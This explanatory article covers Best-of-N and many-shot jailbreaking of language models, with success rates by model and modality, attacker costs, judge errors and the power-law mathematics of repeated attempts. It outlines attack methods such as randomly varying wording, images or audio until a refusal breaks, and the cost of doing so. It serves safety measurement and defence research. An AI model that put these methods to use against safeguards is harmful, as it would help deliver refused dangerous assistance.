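# How jailbreak success grows with an attacker's attempts and with prompt length

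## What do attempts, examples and success rates measure?

A jailbreak is an input that leads a language model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from vast amounts of text, some of which covers weapons, fraud or breaking into computers. Developers therefore add safety training, which rewards the model for declining harmful requests, and many also filter its inputs and outputs. These safeguards have improved, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attackers still get past them at a high rate.

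Most jailbreaks depend on clever wording, but two depend on the number of attempts or examples. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, the attacker resends a request with small random changes, such as odd capitalization, until some version gets through. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) found that success rose along a smooth curve as attempts increased. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker sends a single long prompt containing many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) found a similarly smooth curve as examples were added. If such a curve is reliable, a developer can use it to estimate how many attempts or examples an attacker would need to reach a given success rate, and could report that number as a measure of a safeguard's strength.

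### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, higher values give unlikely tokens more of a chance, and at 0 the software always picks the most likely token. An early word can determine whether the answer becomes a refusal, so the model may refuse a request nine times and help on the tenth.

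In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) measured how often this happens by putting 876 harmful requests to four fairly small models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 per cent of the requests drew a mixture of refusals, partial answers and compliance. Even at temperature 0, between 5 and 12 per cent did so, partly because of rounding differences in the chips' arithmetic and partly because the model that graded the answers was inconsistent. Consistency also depended on the topic. For 89 per cent of requests for copyrighted text, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm varied that much. The overall figure therefore probably overstates how often these models give inconsistent answers to the most serious requests.

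The per-request success probability, p, is the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds. One refusal shows only that p is less than 1.

### Attempts and shots

An attempt is one query to the model together with its response, and N is the number of attempts on one request. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which rises with N even though p stays the same. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of p = 1 per cent, where the chance of at least one success reaches about 60 per cent over 90 attempts. In Best-of-N, each attempt also randomly varies the wording of the request, so p is an average over those variations as well as over the randomness in the model's responses.

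A shot is an example exchange in the prompt in which an assistant complies with a harmful request, and n is the number of shots. Shots take up room in the context window, the amount of text a model can process as input. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the usual window was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, at the start of 2023, and that some models had windows of a million tokens or more a year later. That growth made room for hundreds of shots. Shots work through in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without further training. Developers value this ability because it lets a user show the model a few finished translations or filled-in forms and get more of the same.

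Adding examples, or shots, to a prompt raises p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. Making more attempts leaves p unchanged but gives the attacker more chances to succeed. An attacker can do both by repeatedly sending a prompt that is already full of examples.

### From answers to a success rate

To turn answers into a rate, researchers need a list of requests and a judge. Many take the list from *HarmBench*, in which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) published 510 harmful behaviours that most people would not want a public model to exhibit. Of these, 200 are "standard" requests, which need no accompanying document or image. The team set aside 100 of the 510 for tuning attacks and defences and kept the rest for testing. Hughes and colleagues used 159 standard requests from the test part, in their direct form. Each request therefore accounts for about 0.6 percentage points,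 so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 0.6 per cent with one plain attempt per request means that one request succeeded.

The judge is the classifier or person who decides whether a response counts as a successful jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues trained a language model to do this. It counts any answer that is a clear attempt at the requested task as a success, even if, for example, the code contains mistakes, so that a model's lack of skill isn't mistaken for caution. Hughes and colleagues used GPT-4o as their judge, then read every flagged answer themselves and accepted incomplete ones if they gave relevant information.

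The attack success rate at N attempts, ASR@N, is the share of test requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds on a given request, ASR@1 on average equals the mean of p over the requests. ASR@N is the mean of 1 − (1 − p)^N, which depends on how p varies from request to request. Suppose two models both have an ASR@1 of 1 per cent. The first complies 1 per cent of the time on every request, while the second always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the others. After 1,000 attempts per request, which an attacker can make with a short script, the first model's ASR is almost 100 per cent and the second's is still 1 per cent. A test with one attempt per request would not reveal this difference.

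Real measurements show the same effect. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 49 answers from two Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful requests, at a range of sampling settings. ASR@1 stayed near 20 per cent except at the highest temperatures, while ASR@49 rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, p fell for many requests but rose from practically zero to slightly above zero for more of them, and 49 attempts are enough to exploit a small chance of success.

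The number of attempts can also distort rankings of attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack scored 89 per cent and another 31 per cent. The first had been allowed 392 attempts per request and the second only one. With 392 attempts, an attack has at least a 98 per cent chance of succeeding on any request whose p is at least 1 per cent. Even when two attacks get the same number of attempts, their order can depend on that number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, ran two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini and found that the one with the lower success rate after one attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

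More attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a refusal for a success. Suppose that a judge makes this mistake with one refusal in a hundred, independently each time. A model that never complies would then score 1 per cent at one attempt and 63 per cent at 100. Nguyen and colleagues gave an old model, Llama 2-7B, 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times each. A crude judge, which passes any answer that lacks a stock phrase of refusal, put ASR@100 at 100 per cent. A language model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing put it at 50 per cent, and some of the answers were incoherent or off the subject. The experiment leaves little doubt that repetition alone can break a refusal, but the measured success rate differed by a factor of two between the judges, so an ASR@N means little without a description of its judge.

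### Power laws and exponential decay

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. For attempts, it takes the form 1 − ASR@N ≈ A·N^(−b), where the left side is the share of requests for which all N attempts fail, A is a constant and b is the attempt exponent. With b = 0.3, making ten times as many attempts roughly halves that share, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.501. Halving it again takes another tenfold increase in attempts. With a larger b, the share falls faster as attempts increase.

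If every request has the same fixed chance p of being broken on each attempt, the share still unbroken decays exponentially, with each additional attempt removing the same fraction of what is left. The table gives the share of requests still unbroken under a power law with A = 1 and under exponential decay with p = 1 per cent.

| Attempts per request | Power law, b = 0.3 | Fixed 1% chance per attempt |
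|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 50% | 90% |
| 100 | 25% | 37% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 0.004% |
| 10,000 | 6% | practically none |

Up to 100 attempts, the attacker does better under the power law, but by 1,000 the attacker does better under the exponential. Reducing the failure rate to 1 per cent takes about 460 attempts under the exponential and about 4.6 million under the power law. The two curves are at roughly similar heights up to 100 attempts, so a test that stops there could easily fail to show which one applies. Researchers in this field nearly always plot their results with logarithmic scales on both axes because a power law then appears as a straight line with slope −b, while exponential decay bends ever more steeply downwards.

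In prompt injection, a related attack, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which very strong attacks on that model succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time at one attempt, 33.6 per cent at ten and 63 per cent at 100. A fixed 4.7 per cent chance per attempt would give 38 per cent at ten attempts, close to the measured rate, but 99 per cent at 100. Three points are too few to establish a power law, but they show that extrapolating from the one-attempt rate as if all targets were alike can be badly wrong at larger numbers of attempts. Here it would have made the model look weaker than it was.

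### Three quantities on the vertical axis

Papers on these attacks plot three different things, and because all three fall as the attacker spends more, readers easily take one for another.

Feng and colleagues use 1 − ASR@N, the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts. Hughes and colleagues fitted the power law −log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b), where log is the natural logarithm. As Feng and colleagues point out, 1 − ASR@N and −log(ASR@N) are nearly equal when ASR is close to 100 per cent. At an ASR of 95 per cent they are 0.050 and 0.051, but at 50 per cent they are 0.50 and 0.69, and at 10 per cent 0.90 and 2.30. An exponent fitted to one quantity over the early part of a curve, where success rates are low, therefore does not apply to the other, and a line that is straight when plotted in one quantity will bend when plotted in the other.

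The many-shot law uses the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful response, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to that response. A lower NLL means a likelier response. Anil and colleagues took harmful questions with prewritten answers, placed n shots before each question, and computed the probability of that exact answer. The average NLL across questions followed NLL = C·n^(−γ) + K, where C sets the height of the curve, γ is the shot exponent (the paper writes α), and K is the floor that the NLL approaches as n grows. This measurement needs no sampled answers and no judge. It can also show an improvement in the attack when success is still so rare that a sampling test would record only refusals.

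However, an NLL seldom converts into a success rate. It nearly does for a yes-or-no question, where an NLL of 0.1 means a probability of 90 per cent. But when the answer runs to several paragraphs, the NLL covers only one wording, and countless others would serve the attacker as well. In Anil and colleagues' plots for requests involving deception, the NLL stays above 500, so the model would practically never produce that text word for word, however likely it had become to comply.

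The two laws describe different quantities. The attempt exponent b describes how fast the unbroken share of a set of requests shrinks as the attacker makes more queries, and the shot exponent γ describes how the probability of given answers rises as a single prompt gets longer. If b and γ were both 0.3, that would not mean the two attacks were equally strong.

### A margin stated as a budget

A bridge's safety margin is the load that would break it divided by the heaviest load it should ever carry. A safeguard's margin would be the budget an attacker needs to reach a stated success rate divided by the budget of the attackers the developer worries about, with both measured in attempts, shots, money or time. If an attacker needs 1,000 attempts per request to break half of a set of requests, and the attackers the developer worries about can manage 100 per request, the margin is ten.

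*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) measures an attacker's effort in time. Its hypothetical developer pays a team of testers to get harmful requests past the safeguards and plots the number of requests each tester has fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer then compares this "safeguard evasion cost" curve with the time a novice would be willing to put in. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) uses money instead, reporting the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any request, by random search. Where the search found none, the leaderboard gives a statistical lower bound on the cost. For repeated attempts, *Escaping Alignment* (2026) identifies the exponent and the budget at which the curve changes form as the quantities that matter to a defender.

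The comparison with a bridge is weakest where it treats an attacker as a load, because an attacker can look for a better method, and each method has its own curve. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) argues that a curve of success against attempts depends on the method that generated the attempts and the judge that scored them, as well as on the model. On that view, a margin of ten applies to only one attack, and a developer who wants to claim more has to show that other attacks do no better.

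A defence can alter such a curve in three ways. Suppose that without it the unbroken share of requests after N attempts is N^(−0.3), so that half of the requests are broken within 10 attempts and three quarters within 100. A defence that *shifts* the curve multiplies the number of attempts needed by a constant. If that constant is 100, half are broken within 1,000 attempts and three quarters within 10,000. A defence that *flattens* the curve lowers the exponent b. If b falls from 0.3 to 0.15, half are broken within 100 attempts and three quarters within 10,000, and each further halving of the unbroken share takes a hundred times as many attempts instead of ten times as many. A defence that *caps* the curve limits the number of attempts but doesn't change the success rate up to that limit. If the developer closes an account after ten attempts and the attacker cannot open another, the success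 rate stops at one half.

The same distinction applies to shots. With K at zero, a defence that doubles C multiplies the shots needed for any given NLL by 2^(1/γ). This is a shift, and Anil and colleagues think it only delays an attacker who has a long enough context window. They would prefer an exponent close to zero, so that further examples would give the attacker almost no benefit. A shorter context window would cap the attack, but it would also make the model less useful to everyone with a long document.

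## How does success grow when a request is repeated thousands of times?

Most of the evidence on repetition at this scale comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which Hughes and colleagues released in December 2024. The paper tested leading models of that year, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The version presented in 2025 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, added OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and kept the same headline figures. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the success rates describe the models of 2024. Later studies of repeated attempts still start from the paper's method and the shape of its curve.

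### From one run to a curve

In this attack, a program applies a random combination of small changes to a harmful request, sends the result to the model and passes the answer to a judge. If the judge flags the answer as harmful, the program moves on to the next request. Otherwise it tries a new variation, up to a limit of 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and audio.

For text, the changes are jumbled letters, random capitals and an occasional wrong character. For images, the program writes the request into a picture and varies the lettering, colours and position. For audio, it takes recordings of people reading the request aloud and varies the speed, pitch, volume and background sound. The team found the method while testing audio models, which had held up well against any single such change. A month earlier, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) had also asked how far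 simple random changes weaken safety training, because most known jailbreaks took money or skill.

The loop needs no access to the model's internals and does not use earlier failures to choose the next variation. Each attempt on a request is therefore an independent draw with the same p, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N requires. The formula does not fit attacks that refine their wording after each refusal.

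To limit false alarms over so many attempts, Hughes and colleagues had the program ignore answers of 50 words or fewer and answers that hardly differed from the request. They also reviewed the flagged answers themselves, but the program stopped trying a request once it had flagged an answer. If a reviewer then rejected that answer, they counted the request as a failed jailbreak even though it had attempts left. The published success rates at large N are therefore probably a little too low.

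A run of the loop records the number of the first successful attempt for each request. To turn these numbers into a curve without doing many more runs, the team used the bootstrap, a statistical method that simulates new samples by redrawing from an existing one. For each request, they drew the recorded outcomes in random order until the success came up. They repeated this 100 times for the whole set, then used the average success rate at every N for the curve and the spread between the simulated runs for the error bars. For example, if a request broke on attempt 400, its record holds 399 failures and one success. In a random order, the success is equally likely to fall in any of the 400 places, so the request counts as broken within 100 attempts in a quarter of the simulated runs.

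This procedure overestimates the attacker's success at small N. Suppose a request has a p of 1 per cent. It takes 100 attempts to break on average, but it may break by luck on the third, and the redrawing then treats it as a request that breaks one time in three. Averaged over all possible runs, the estimated success rate at one attempt is about 4.7 per cent instead of 1. If the curve is a power law, the error mainly raises the curve rather than changing its slope. The error disappears at the end of the run, because every recorded outcome is then in use. The headline figures are therefore simple counts of the requests that broke, 124 of 159 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 141 for GPT-4o.

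### Success rates for text, images and audio

Those counts give success rates of 78 and 89 per cent after 10,000 attempts, compared with 0.6 per cent for one plain attempt on Sonnet. One plain attempt never succeeded on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives the success rates for each kind of input after the full number of attempts.

| Model | Text, N = 10,000 | Images, N = 7,200 | Audio, N = 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
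| GPT-4o-mini | 95% | 67% | |
| Llama 3 8B | 94% | | |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92% | 88% | |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% (Realtime version) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64% | 46% | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 52% | | |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |
| DiVA (open audio model) | | | 87% |

Images worked less well than text on every model that took both. The smaller number of image attempts doesn't explain the gap on GPT-4o, since text had already reached 87 per cent success by 7,200 attempts. The Gemini models were most vulnerable to audio. Hughes and colleagues had switched off Google's optional safety filter, as they assumed an attacker would, so the Gemini figures measure only the models' own refusals.

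On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, much of the success came early. The estimated success rate was 41 per cent after 100 attempts, more than half of the rate after 10,000. On the Gemini models, less than a third of the final successes came within the first 100 attempts. A test that stopped there would have put the success rate on Gemini 1.5 Pro at 11 per cent, but it reached 50 per cent after 10,000 attempts.

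Two of the targets had defences built to stop many kinds of attack. One was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. After 10,000 attempts, attacks had succeeded on 94 per cent of requests against the ordinary version of the model and 52 per cent against the version with circuit breaking. The defence helped, but a model that gives way on more than half of the harmful requests is hardly secure. The final rates alone do not show whether the defence shifted the curve of success against attempts or flattened it.

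Cygnet, a commercial system from Gray Swan, combined circuit breaking with other, undisclosed defences. It held the attack's success rate to 5 per cent over 6,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues then changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message, and the rate rose to 67 per cent according to their text or 86 per cent according to their figure. Either way, the earlier 5 per cent was a poor estimate of what an attacker who controls the system prompt could achieve. In 90 per cent of the answers that the judge flagged, the defence had triggered and cut the answer off, but only after some harmful information had come out.

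A later figure for a newer model is lower. The Center for AI Safety's *Diffusion LLMs for Adversarial Attack Generation* reports that Best-of-N succeeded on 13 per cent of a set of harmful goals against GPT-5. It does not give the number of attempts, so the figure cannot be plotted on any of the 2024 curves.

### Fitting the power law

Hughes and colleagues fitted their law, −log(ASR@N) = a·N^(−b), to each model's curve by taking logarithms again. This gives the straight line log(−log(ASR@N)) = log a − b·log N, whose intercept and slope they found by ordinary linear regression. They skipped the first five points and spaced the rest evenly on a logarithmic scale so that the thousands of points at large N would not dominate the fit.

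The lines fit the data well over several orders of magnitude of N for all three kinds of input. According to the team, the slope b was similar for many models, and the models differed mainly in the intercept, which sets how high the curve starts. If that held exactly, a more resistant model would need a fixed multiple of another model's attempts to reach any given success rate.

The published success rates don't fit that pattern as neatly. The next table lists the text results at 100 and 1,000 attempts from the team's cost analysis, along with the exponent calculated from each pair. The last column gives the cost of the full run.

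| Model | ASR@100 | ASR@1,000 | b from 100 to 1,000 | b from 1,000 to 10,000 | Cost at N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 85% | 0.44 | 0.49 | $321 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 0.40 | 0.32 | $1,311 |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 0.38 | 0.39 | $866 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 0.28 | 0.27 | $1,352 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 0.29 | 0.29 | $2,167 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 0.26 | 0.24 | $3,428 |

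For Claude 3.5 Sonnet and both Gemini models, the exponent hardly changes from one factor of ten to the next, as a power law requires. The attack's progress speeds up slightly on the GPT models, which Hughes and colleagues also noticed on GPT-4o as a gentle downward bend. It slows down on Claude 3 Opus, which the team attributes to the rejected answers that ended some runs early. The GPT-4o-mini exponent at large N is based on only the two dozen or so requests still unbroken at 1,000 attempts.

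However, the exponents vary between models, from about 0.24 to almost 0.5, and these differences greatly affect how many attempts an attacker needs. If the lines stayed straight beyond the data, raising the success rate to 95 per cent would take about 88,000 attempts per request on GPT-4o and about 3.2 million on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 10,000 attempts, the two models' success rates are only 11 percentage points apart.

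The formula also assumes that every request will eventually succeed, because as N grows, a·N^(−b) goes to zero and the success rate goes to 100 per cent. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this may be true but say that it needs testing at much larger N. They used the fit to predict success at the full budget from the first 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. However, *Escaping Alignment* disputes that the curve is a clean power law.

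### What the attempts cost

Hughes and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts on GPT-4o cost about $9 and give a success rate of about 50 per cent. On GPT-4o-mini, the cost was less than $2 and the success rate was slightly higher. These figures include the cost of judging the responses, which was 95 per cent of the total for the cheaper models. An attacker who wants one answer can save most of that money by reading the responses instead.

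The team did not state whether the sums cover one request or all 159, but the pattern of costs suggests they cover all 159. The full run cost nearly seven times as much on Gemini 1.5 Flash as on GPT-4o-mini, although almost all of the money in both cases was spent on the same judge. This is probably because far more requests kept failing on the Gemini model and so used more attempts.

If so, the $9 listed for the first 100 attempts on GPT-4o is probably too low. The listed costs rise almost exactly in proportion to the number of attempts, whereas real spending should be fastest at the start, when the program is still working on every request. If the team divided the bill for a whole run evenly over the attempts, the first 100 would have cost nearer $30, or about 20 cents for each of the 159 requests. For most of these models in 2024, money would not have stopped anyone from making 100 attempts,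 and an ordinary person could have afforded 10,000 attempts on a single request.

### Resampling and varied wording

Repetition alone explains only part of the attack's success. Hughes and colleagues tested this by sending each request 500 times in its original wording at temperature 1. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 500 varied attempts broke about 57 per cent of the requests, 22 times as many as 500 plain ones. Varied attempts broke about 66 per cent on GPT-4o and 23 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, each about 3.5 times the plain rate. (The paper's discussion of this test appears to assign the GPT-4o and Sonnet figures to the wrong models, judging by its cost analysis.) With images, plain repetition never succeeded on Sonnet. With audio, variation multiplied the success rate by 3 on GPT-4o and by 4.75 on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

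The multiples imply that 500 plain repetitions broke roughly 19 per cent of requests on GPT-4o and 2.6 per cent on Sonnet. The gain from repeating a request therefore depends heavily on the model. On the older Llama 2-7B, Nguyen and colleagues broke none of the requests with a single plain attempt, but 100 plain attempts broke half of them as scored by the stricter judge.

Setting the temperature to 0 is another way to separate the two sources of chance, because nearly all the randomness that remains comes from the wording. At that setting, repeating a request unchanged gained almost nothing over 500 attempts, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro, while varying the wording still worked. Over 10,000 text attempts, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the attack's success rate by 0.7 per cent on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 per cent on Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the other models in between. The reduction was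 larger for audio. The team guesses that audio models filter their input heavily, which removes part of the variation.

A simple case shows why variation helps so much. Suppose that a model never complies with a certain request in its plain wording, but that one random variation in 100 gives it a 30 per cent chance of complying. Repeating the plain wording will never work. An attacker who varies the wording at random, without knowing which variations are effective, has a p of 0.3 per cent and a 78 per cent chance of at least one success in 500 attempts.

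To test how reliably the successful prompts work, Hughes and colleagues sent each one another 100 times. At temperature 1, the text prompts worked again 46 per cent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 per cent on Claude 3 Opus, but only 24 to 26 per cent on the GPT models and about 15 per cent on the Gemini models. The average for text across the six models was 29 per cent. The averages for images and audio were 25 and 15 per cent. The paper's introduction gives approximately 20 per cent, which may be a loose average over all three kinds of input. One caption gives 32 per cent for text, which does not match the numbers beneath it.

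Most of the prompts that had succeeded at temperature 1 either worked every time or failed every time at temperature 0. Their average success rate at temperature 0 was about 33 per cent across the six models, although the same caption also gives 47 per cent. This suggests that in roughly a third of cases the variation had made compliance the model's most likely response. In the other cases a refusal was still the most likely response, and the attacker had succeeded by chance.

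The team found no meaningful patterns in the variations that succeeded. No type of change was linked to any type of request, and a model shown lists of prompts that had and had not worked against it could not tell the two groups apart. The team concluded that the attack works by adding variance to the input, which widens the range of the model's possible responses, and not through any special effect of jumbled letters or capitals.

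The evidence for that is good, but it doesn't rule out another cause. Garbled text may also look less like the requests a model learned to refuse in training. In that case, even one varied attempt would be more likely to succeed, on average, than a plain one. Either effect would make varied attempts beat plain ones at N = 500, but the two would need different remedies. Training on garbled requests might remove an unfamiliarity effect, but a model that responds erratically to small changes could still be just as vulnerable to another source of variation.

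Attempts also have to differ to count. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that part of their experiment had used a fixed prompt at temperature 0. The 100 attempts at each request differed only because of small irregularities in how the hardware grouped its calculations, so they were in effect one attempt copied 100 times. Each response looked normal, so reading them did not reveal the fault. They reran the experiment at temperature 1 and now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts, then taking the median over the requests. In their corrected experiments, this median was between 0.97 and 1. Without this check, a developer could report that a model had withstood 10,000 attempts when it had in effect faced only a few.

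### Hard requests and easy ones

Some of the 159 requests succeeded right away on nearly every model, and others took thousands of attempts. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each had needed and compared the rankings between models. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. For most pairs of models, it was between 0.6 and 0.8. When the team repeated the attack on GPT-4o-mini with different random numbers, the rankings from separate runs correlated at 0.78 and 0.86. Rankings from two different models were therefore almost as similar as rankings from repeated runs on the same model, and much of the remaining difference may be due to chance.

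The most likely explanation is that developers trained their models to refuse similar requests about equally firmly. The model with circuit breakers was the exception, with correlations of 0.3 to 0.5. Its defence seems to block different requests than the other models' defences do, as well as more of them.

The agreement covers only the order in which requests succeed. The same request could take ten attempts on one model and thousands on another, so a developer can use results from an older model to guess which requests will succeed first, but not how many attempts they will take.

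Within each run, the number of attempts needed to break a request was spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between easy and hard requests. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, going from 100 to 1,000 attempts broke another 23 per cent of the requests, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 broke another 22 per cent. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where fewer requests remained unbroken by then, the gains were 22 and 15 per cent.

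This spread in difficulty explains why the curves climb so slowly after a fast start, and the same effect appears in Zhang and colleagues' reproduction of the text attack. They made 100 attempts on each of 100 HarmBench requests against three small open models with no added defence. On Gemma-2-9B, 4.3 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and 100 attempts broke 62 per cent of the requests. If every request had been equally difficult, 100 attempts would have broken nearly 99 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, 11 and 17 per cent of single attempts succeeded, but all 100 attempts failed on 11 and 8 per cent of the requests, compared with practically none if the requests had been equally difficult.

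## Why would independent attempts produce a power law?

If each attempt at a request has the same independent probability p of success, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. Yet the average over the requests that Hughes and colleagues tested follows something close to a power law, which is much slower. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Six of them were also on Hughes's team, and they reused the Best-of-N data. Their title refers to *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), in which Brown and colleagues reported the same pattern for language models making repeated attempts at maths problems.

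Independent attempts can produce a power law because requests differ in difficulty. A small share of them have a very low per-attempt success probability p, and these keep the average failure rate up long after attempts on the others have succeeded. Even *Escaping Alignment* treats this averaging effect as well established.

### How exponentials add up

Suppose that half of the requests in a test have a p of 30 per cent, a quarter have 3 per cent, an eighth have 0.3 per cent, and so on, with each group half as large and ten times as hard as the one before. Ten attempts per request break 97 per cent of the first group but only about a quarter of the second. A hundred attempts break 95 per cent of the second group and about a quarter of the third. Each tenfold increase in attempts breaks roughly one more group, which leaves about half as many requests unbroken.

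Over the whole test, the unbroken share is 44 per cent after 10 attempts, 23 per cent after 100, 11 per cent after 1,000 and 6 per cent after 10,000. It roughly halves each time the number of attempts grows tenfold, so it follows a power law with b = 0.3, even though the unbroken share within each group in the mixture decays exponentially.

The exponent b depends on how quickly the groups shrink. If each group were a tenth the size of the one before, ten times as many attempts would cut the unbroken share to about a tenth, and b would be 1. If no group had a success rate below 0.3 per cent per attempt, the unbroken share would fall exponentially after the first few hundred attempts.

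### From the distribution of p to the exponent

Real requests don't come in neat groups, so the general argument uses a density, f(p), which describes how thickly the requests lie around each value of p. The unbroken share after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this density:

1 − ASR@N = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N f(p) dp

When p is small, (1 − p)^N is almost equal to e^(−Np). All N attempts therefore fail about 37 per cent of the time for a request with p = 1/N, but only about 0.005 per cent of the time for one with p = 10/N. When N is large, practically all the requests for which every attempt has failed have a p of at most a few times 1/N, so only the left tail of the distribution of p, close to zero, still affects the overall failure rate.

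Now suppose that in this tail f(p) is approximately C·p^(b−1), where C is a constant. The integral becomes that of C·p^(b−1)·e^(−Np). To see how it depends on N, substitute u = Np, so that p = u/N and dp = du/N. The term p^(b−1) then contributes a factor of N^(1−b) and dp a factor of 1/N, which together make N^(−b):

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−b) · ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du = C · Γ(b) · N^(−b)

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on N and is about 2.2 for b = 0.4. The failures are therefore proportional to N^(−b).

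With this tail, the share of requests whose p is below 1/N is (C/b)·N^(−b). For any b between 0 and 1, the share still unbroken after N attempts is 89 to 100 per cent of that. So the number of requests still unbroken after 1,000 attempts is about the same as the number with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on any one attempt.

Schaeffer and colleagues' sufficiency theorem states that a density proportional to p^(b−1) near zero always leads to failures proportional to N^(−b) when N is large, and their necessity theorem states the converse. The converse requires a reasonably smooth density and no block of requests with p exactly zero, since requests that can never succeed would keep the failure rate from falling to zero. As printed, it also requires the density to be continuous at zero, which rules out any b below 1. This is a flaw in how the theorem is stated more than in the idea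 behind it. An older result, Karamata's theorem, gives the same conclusion for the share of requests below any small p, without that condition.

A flat density near zero corresponds to b = 1. For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the unbroken share after N attempts is exactly 1/(N + 1). When b is below 1, the density rises without limit as p approaches zero, so very hard requests are much more common than under an even spread. The exponents that Schaeffer and colleagues list for text jailbreaks are all below 0.5.

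### A worked example

The Beta distribution is a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1). Near zero the second factor is close to 1, so the distribution has the required tail, with b equal to α. Its average is α/(α + β), and the success rate has an exact formula:

ASR@N = 1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] · [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)]

With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the average p is 0.09, and the unbroken share approaches 1.69·N^(−0.4) as N grows. The table compares this mixed set with one where every request has p = 0.09.

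| Attempts per request | ASR, mixed set | Unbroken, mixed set | 1.69·N^(−0.4) | Unbroken if every p is 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41% | 59% | 67% | 39% |
| 100 | 74% | 26% | 27% | under 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 11% | 11% | practically none |
| 10,000 | 96% | 4% | 4% | practically none |

Both sets have an ASR@1 of 9 per cent, but by 100 attempts one is completely broken and a quarter of the requests in the other are still unbroken. The simple power law is inaccurate for small N, giving an impossible unbroken share of 169 per cent at N = 1, but from about 100 attempts it is accurate to within 2 per cent.

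The requests still unsolved are also harder on average than the set the attacker started with. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies how to spend a fixed budget of attempts on a set of problems, gives the rule for the Beta case. After n attempts, the values of p for the unsolved problems follow a Beta distribution with β + n in place of β, so their average is α/(α + β + n). In the example, the average falls from 9 per cent at the start to 0.4 per cent after 100 failed attempts and 0.04 per cent after 1,000. It falls because the easier requests drop out, while on each request that remains, the next attempt is as likely to succeed as the first.

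### Evidence for varied difficulty

If attempts are independent, it follows mathematically that the right mixture of easy and hard requests makes the average success rate rise slowly with more attempts. Whether real requests have that mixture is an empirical question.

Schaeffer and colleagues plotted a separate curve for each of the 159 jailbreak requests and for each of 128 maths problems that Brown and colleagues had put to Pythia, a family of open models. Every curve fell exponentially, while the average over a set usually followed a power law. However, these plots are a weaker test than they appear. The team estimated each success rate by averaging over random subsets of the recorded attempts, which gives a nearly exponential curve for any record with a fair number of successes, whatever order they came in. The jailbreak runs also stopped soon after the first success. If a record has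 one success in n attempts, the estimated chance of success within N attempts is N/n, which is a straight line. In an appendix, the team acknowledges that stopping early meant the jailbreak attempts were not fully independent samples, but treats the problem as a minor correction.

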